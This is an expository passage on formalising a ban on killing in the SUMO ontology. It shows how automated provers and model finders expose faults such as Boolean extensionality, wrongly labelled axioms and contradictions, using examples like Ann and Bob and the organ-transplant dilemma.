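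Most provers work by refutation. To show that the axioms imply a statement, the prover adds the statement's negation to them and searches for a contradiction. This suits the second check, which requires a proof. The other two checks succeed only if no proof exists, and a prover's failure to find one within a time limit does not show that. For these checks, a model finder tries to construct a small imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true. If it succeeds, the axioms are consistent, and they do not imply anything that is false in that situation.

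A few tests for the rule might look like this:

| Facts in the file | Question | Right answer | Tool that can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is asleep | Is Ann forbidden to kill him? | yes | prover |
| Bob is asleep | Is Ann forbidden to poison him to death? | yes | prover |
| Ann neither kills Bob nor waters his plants | Is she forbidden to water them? | no | model finder |
| Ann has killed Bob | Ought she to kill his neighbour? | no | model finder |
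| Ann has killed Bob | Do the axioms contradict each other? | no | model finder |

The last three questions look too silly to ask, but one natural way of encoding the rule gets all of them wrong.

### The organ transplant

Goertzel tried out the ethics ontology on a well-known dilemma. Five patients are dying, and a surgeon could save them all with the organs of one healthy person. Many people who would divert a trolley to save five would not allow this. Goertzel reduced the five patients to one for simplicity, defined an organ transplant as a kind of surgery, and produced proofs of three inferences:

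| Theory | When the surgery happens |
|---|---|
| Deontology | if the healthy patient has given informed consent |
| Virtue ethics | if there is consent and the surgeon is practically wise |
| Utilitarianism | if and only if utility is higher after the surgery than before it |

All three conclusions are about what happens, not about what the surgeon may do. Suppose the healthy patient consents and the surgeon goes home instead. Under the deontological version, the surgeon has done nothing wrong, but going home contradicts an axiom, much as Ann's killing of Bob did under formula (1).

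The first two inferences also work in only one direction. Without consent, a prover can derive nothing from them, so a surgeon who takes organs from an unwilling patient breaks no rule in the file. The utilitarian version can rule an operation out, but it compares utility after the surgery with utility before it, whereas the surgeon is choosing between operating and not operating. In the original case, if utility is the number of people alive, killing the donor lowers it from six to five, so the prover infers that the surgery does not happen. But without the surgery only one of the six will survive, so a utilitarian who counts lives would operate.

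Goertzel ran out of time to include more anatomy, such as the fact that healthy primates have two kidneys, so taking one would not kill the donor. The example therefore tests reasoning about consent and utility more than it tests a ban on killing.

Goertzel would have preferred the first inference to conclude that the surgeon is *permitted* to operate. SUMO can easily express this, but the export to the format that provers such as Vampire read did not yet handle modal or higher-order logic well, so Goertzel settled for first-order versions as a proof of concept.

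### Only two sentences

A common way to fit `modalAttribute` into first-order logic is to turn the sentence inside it into a quoted string of characters. The prover then cannot reason about the parts of that sentence. It cannot derive a ban on "Ann kills Bob with poison" from a ban on "Ann kills Bob", because these are two different strings. Benzmüller and Pease report in *Higher-Order Aspects and Context in SUMO* that this method fails on at least seven of their nine test questions.

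They used higher-order logic instead, where a relation can take a sentence as its argument. But the usual version of higher-order logic includes a principle called Boolean extensionality, which makes two sentences equal whenever they have the same truth value. Since there are only two truth values, there are in effect only two sentences, and the prover now derives far too much. Let K be "Ann kills Bob" and W be "Ann waters Bob's plants", and suppose she does neither:

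```
1.  F K        the rule
2.  ¬K         on record
3.  ¬W         on record
4.  K ↔ W      from 2 and 3
5.  K = W      from 4, by Boolean extensionality
6.  F W        from 1 and 5, putting W in place of K
```

Ann is forbidden to water the plants because she is not watering them, and the same steps forbid everything else she is not doing. The ban is written O¬K, and ¬K is true, so every true sentence is obligatory. If principle D also holds, no false sentence is obligatory. "It ought to be" then means the same as "it is", which was the fault in Mally's 1926 system.

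If Ann kills Bob, ¬K is false but still obligatory, so every false sentence is obligatory. "Ann kills the neighbour" is false, so she ought to kill the neighbour. The rule also forbids her to kill the neighbour, and D does not allow both. A single killing therefore makes the whole file inconsistent, which the deontic operator was supposed to prevent.

Benzmüller and Pease noticed the fault in sentences about knowledge. In their example, Mary likes Bill, Chris knows that Sue likes whomever Mary likes, and everyone knows that Chris is Chris. It should not follow that Chris knows Sue likes Bill, since nobody has told him that Mary does. But "Chris is Chris" and "Mary likes Bill" are both true, so by extensionality Chris knows the second because he knows the first. Their prover, LEO-II, found this unwanted proof in 0.08 seconds.

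They give a similar example with SUMO's `hasPurpose`, the relation that seemed the best choice for recognizing an intentional killing. Suppose Ann shoots a rabbit, and the bullet also kills Bob, who is behind a hedge. The purpose of the shot was that the rabbit be dead. Because "The rabbit is dead" and "Bob is dead" are both true, the prover infers that the purpose of the shot was that Bob be dead, which makes the accident count as an intentional killing.

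Benzmüller and Pease think the principle is acceptable for sentences about time, except perhaps where an ontology needs a finer treatment of time. SUMO's axioms for killing seem to need one. Suppose Ann has killed Bob, and someone records, without dates, that Bob is not living and that Ann is not dead. "Bob is living" and "Ann is dead" are then both false, so the principle makes them equal. The living-to-dead axiom implies that Bob was living just before the killing. Replacing "Bob is living" with "Ann is dead" then implies that Ann was dead just before she killed him.

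### The rule with worlds written in

Their remedy is to stop treating a sentence as a truth value and to treat it as a function from possible worlds to truth values. "Ann kills Bob" is then the function that gives "true" for the worlds where she kills him and "false" for the rest. The logical words get new definitions to match. Benzmüller and Pease define a general modal operator with a relation between worlds. For obligation, let `Ideal(x,w,v)` mean that, relative to world w, v is one of the ideal worlds for agent x. Then:

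```
(¬φ)(w)       =   ¬φ(w)
(φ ∨ ψ)(w)    =   φ(w) ∨ ψ(w)
(Oₓ φ)(w)     =   ∀v (Ideal(x,w,v) → φ(v))
φ is valid    =   ∀w φ(w)
```

If we apply these definitions to rule (6), the operator disappears and every predicate gains a place for a world:

```
(19)  ∀w∀x∀y (Bound(x,w) ∧ Protected(y,w) ∧ x ≠ y →
        ∀v (Ideal(x,w,v) →
              ¬∃e (Killing(e,v) ∧ agent(e,x,v) ∧ patient(e,y,v))))

      ∀x∀w∃v Ideal(x,w,v)
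```

The first formula means that if x is bound and y is someone else who is protected, then x does not kill y in any world that is ideal for x. An exception for self-defence would go inside its last bracket and take v as an argument. The variable e ranges over the events of all worlds, so `Killing(e,v)` has to mean that e is a killing that occurs in v. The second formula is principle D. Both formulas are in ordinary first-order logic, with quantifiers that also range over worlds.

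The derivation about the plants now stops at line 4. If a is the actual world, the records give only K(a) ↔ W(a). To put W in place of K, the prover would need the two functions to agree in every world, and it is easy to describe a situation where they do not:

| World | Ann kills Bob | Ann waters his plants | Ideal for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (actual) | no | no | yes |
| b | no | yes | yes |

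Ann kills Bob in neither of the model's two ideal worlds, so killing him is forbidden. She waters his plants in one of them, so watering the plants is permitted. The rule and the facts are true in this model, but "Ann is forbidden to water the plants" is false, so no correct prover can derive that sentence from the rule and the facts.

Benzmüller and Pease reran the question about Chris in this form. LEO-II did not find a proof in 24 hours. When they added that Chris *knows* that Mary likes Bill, it found one in a fraction of a second, as it should.

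The translation still treats two sentences as the same if they are true in exactly the same worlds. Benzmüller and Pease complain that with extensionality, anyone who knows that 1 + 1 = 2 also knows Fermat's Last Theorem. Possible worlds do not solve this problem, because both statements are true in every world. This is a serious defect in a theory of knowledge, but it matters much less for a ban on killing. There it only means that an author cannot escape the ban by rewording an act's description in a logically equivalent way.

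### Facts, definitions and file formats

Authors no longer have to do the translation by hand. The TPTP, a library of test problems and file formats for provers, has supported modal logics since its release 9.0.0 in 2024. Steen and Sutcliffe (2025), in *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics*, list formal ethics among the uses they have in mind. According to TPTP's *The Non-classical Logics*, the format has separate connectives for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden". Ann's part of the rule might look like this:

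```
tff(semantics,logic,
    $deontic_modal ==
      [ $domains == $constant,
        $designation == $rigid,
        $terms == $global,
        $modalities == $modal_system_D ] ).

tff(ann_may_not_kill,axiom,
    ! [Y: $i] :
      ( ( protected(Y) & ( Y != ann ) )
     => ( {$forbidden(#ann)} @
          ( ? [E: $i] :
              ( killing(E) & agent(E,ann) & patient(E,Y) ) ) ) ) ).
```

The first statement declares the logic. `$constant` gives every possible world the same domain, `$rigid` means that a name like "ann" refers to the same individual in every world, and `$modal_system_D` selects standard deontic logic. There are no defaults, so an author has to choose each setting.

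The second statement is the rule. `!` and `?` mean "for all" and "there is", and `#ann` marks the prohibition as Ann's. In the logic that Steen and Sutcliffe describe, such a label must be a constant, not a variable, so each person under the prohibition needs a separate formula. Formula (19) avoids this because x is an ordinary variable in `Ideal(x,w,v)`.

The word `axiom` in the second statement matters because TPTP, by default, treats an axiom as true in every world and a hypothesis as true only in the actual one. The rule and the definitions have to be axioms, because the ban covers poison only if poisoning someone to death is also killing in the ideal worlds. Reports of what has happened have to be hypotheses. Labeling them as axioms causes the same faults as extensionality, even in a logic that otherwise avoids those faults. If someone enters "Ann does not water Bob's plants" as an axiom,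 she waters them in no ideal world, so watering them is forbidden. If someone enters "Ann has killed Bob" as an axiom, she has killed him in her ideal worlds too, so the file is inconsistent.

### An obligation to kill Mary

Standard deontic logic may be the wrong choice, and the LogiKEy method of Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre lets authors compare it with other logics. The method has three layers. The bottom layer defines a deontic logic inside higher-order logic, much as the definitions above do. The middle layer contains a moral or legal theory, and the top layer contains particular cases. An author can replace the logic without needing a new prover. Encoding Åqvist's system E, a logic of conditional obligation, takes about 30 lines, and Benzmüller and colleagues proved that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

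Their main example comes from European data protection law:

1. Personal data must be processed lawfully.
2. If data have been processed unlawfully, the company must erase them.
3. If data are processed lawfully, the company must keep them, because of its contract with the customer.
4. The company has processed the data of a man called Peter unlawfully.

This is a contrary-to-duty case with the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle about helping the neighbours. Under standard deontic logic, the provers derived both that the company ought to erase Peter's data and that it ought not to. Benzmüller and colleagues then asked an irrelevant question, whether it is obligatory to kill someone called Mary, and the provers found a proof that it is. No rule in the file mentioned killing, and the proof succeeded only because the rules contradicted each other.

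When the rules were rewritten with system E's conditional operator, the model finder Nitpick found a situation in which they were all true, and the obligation to kill Mary no longer followed.

Asking the prover an absurd question is an easy test that authors could run routinely. For the rule about killing, a good question is "ought Ann to kill the neighbour?", because a proof that she ought to would reveal extensionality, a fact entered as an axiom, or a contradiction elsewhere in the ontology.

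### How well the provers do

Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller (2025), in *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics*, tested the translation on a library of 600 modal problems. They ran 580 of these under five logics and three treatments of the domain, which gave 8,700 problems, and added 20 that combine several operators. Each system had 60 seconds per problem.

One of the five was D, the logic of standard deontic logic. It accounted for 1,740 problems:

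| Approach, logic D | Proved | Disproved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into classical logic | 576 | 977 | 1,553 |
| Provers built for modal logic | 567 | 756 | 1,323 |
| All systems together | 598 | 1,044 | 1,642 |

The two approaches perform similarly on proofs, but the translation into higher-order logic is much better at disproofs, mainly because of Nitpick, which alone disproved 961 problems. An author needs disproofs to show that Ann may water the plants. The translation also solved all 20 combined problems, which Steen and colleagues believe nobody had done before. Combined problems matter here because a rule about intentional killing needs operators for both obligation and desire.

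Most of these problems are short logical exercises. Only ten come from the library's group of applications, so the results are weak evidence about a rule that draws on thousands of axioms. In an older test, Benzmüller and Pease gave LEO-II all 3,577 translated axioms of SUMO's upper ontology together with each of their nine questions. LEO-II answered in 2.5 to 4.5 seconds when it first discarded axioms that shared no vocabulary with the question, directly or through other axioms, but took over 40 seconds when it began without this filter.

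Brown and colleagues had more mixed results in 2023 with their translation of SUMO into set theory, which leaves out the deontic operators. They proved 23 queries with an interactive system, where a person guides the proof, and split the proofs into 4,880 smaller problems for automatic provers. The best prover, Zipperposition, solved 77 percent within 60 seconds each, Vampire solved 68 percent, and Leo-III, a successor of LEO-II, solved 40 percent. The provers usually could not prove a whole query alone, even though they received only the axioms they needed. Arithmetic was one of the obstacles. Vampire solved 39 of the 100 small problems from the proof that 3 times 4 is 12. Adding worlds to every predicate, as in (19), should make the search harder, and Brown and colleagues planned to measure by how much.

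SUMO's developers have since added their own tools. SUMO's *What's New* page lists a set of modal logic tests in TPTP format in October 2025 and a prover called SUPr, which they optimized for reasoning with SUMO, in July 2026. A new version of Sigma, the program for browsing and querying SUMO, has run in a web browser since August 2026.

Provers can have faults too. Two of the modal provers that Steen and colleagues tested gave opposite answers on 11 problems, and cross-checks suggested that one of them, nanoCoP-M, was unsound. It is sensible to check important results with at least two provers.

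### Contradictions in the ontology

Even a faultless rule about killing may give worthless results, because it relies on the rest of the ontology. If SUMO contains a contradiction anywhere, even in its axioms about the weather, then both "Ann may kill Bob" and "Ann may not kill Bob" follow from it in classical logic.

Pease and Schulz report in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that they typically find a few contradictions in SUMO each year, often after very long chains of reasoning. Asking a prover to derive a falsehood from the whole ontology rarely works because there are too many axioms to combine. Provers do better with a coherent part of it, so Pease and Schulz translated SUMO into 2,094,675 first-order formulas and used a program to generate 45,387 overlapping subsets, each built around particular terms. Vampire took more than a day to search the subsets and found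 a contradiction in one of them, with a proof of 120 steps.

The proof of the contradiction involved the United Nations and cyclones in the Southern Ocean. To find the faulty axiom, Pease and Schulz had a program remove the axioms in the proof one at a time and try to derive the contradiction again. That axiom implied that anything *located* in an air stream is a gas, even a bird flying through it. SUMO classifies the United Nations as a collection, which cannot be a gas, and any other collection would have led to the same contradiction. They replaced "located in" with "part of", and the provers no longer found the contradiction.

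Pease and Schulz point out that a proof depends only on the axioms it uses, so a contradiction in the axioms about the weather need not invalidate a proof about Ann. If a prover reaches a contradiction without using the negated question, the axioms are inconsistent and the proof doesn't answer the question. If it does use the negated question, they regard the proof as valid for the axioms that appear in it. This assumes that those axioms are consistent with one another, which whoever encodes the rule can check separately. A proof about Ann and Bob might use twenty axioms, and a model finder has a fair chance of showing that they are consistent by finding a situation where all twenty are true.

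No such check is available for SUMO as a whole, which is far too large for model finders. Pease and Schulz's search could also easily miss a contradiction between the living-to-dead axiom and the SUO-KIF version of the rule, because both are higher-order and the program that generates the subsets works only with the first-order translation. An author should test the two together in a form like (19), with worlds and times as explicit arguments.

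### Valid proofs from bad definitions

Some errors produce no contradiction. SUMO describes pretending as an attempt to make someone believe something false, but one of its axioms once required that belief to be true. If Ann pretended that Bob's poisoned tea was harmless, and this was all she wanted him to believe, a prover could correctly derive from that axiom that the tea was harmless. First-order tests had missed the mistake. Benzmüller and Pease came across it during their experiments and changed "true" to "false".

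The definitions of killing can contain the same kind of error. For example, given the axiom that only organisms kill, a prover can show that the warehouse robot never breaks the prohibition. The proof is valid, so a better prover would not reveal the error. The author can find it by writing a test case in which a robot running Bob over should count as a breach, then seeing that the program does not report one.

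But whoever writes a test chooses the expected answers. Someone who agrees with Thomson will expect the program to let Ann kill the man falling towards her, and someone who agrees with McMahan will expect it to forbid it. Each can write a definition of self-defence that passes all their own tests, and a prover will confirm both sets of results.
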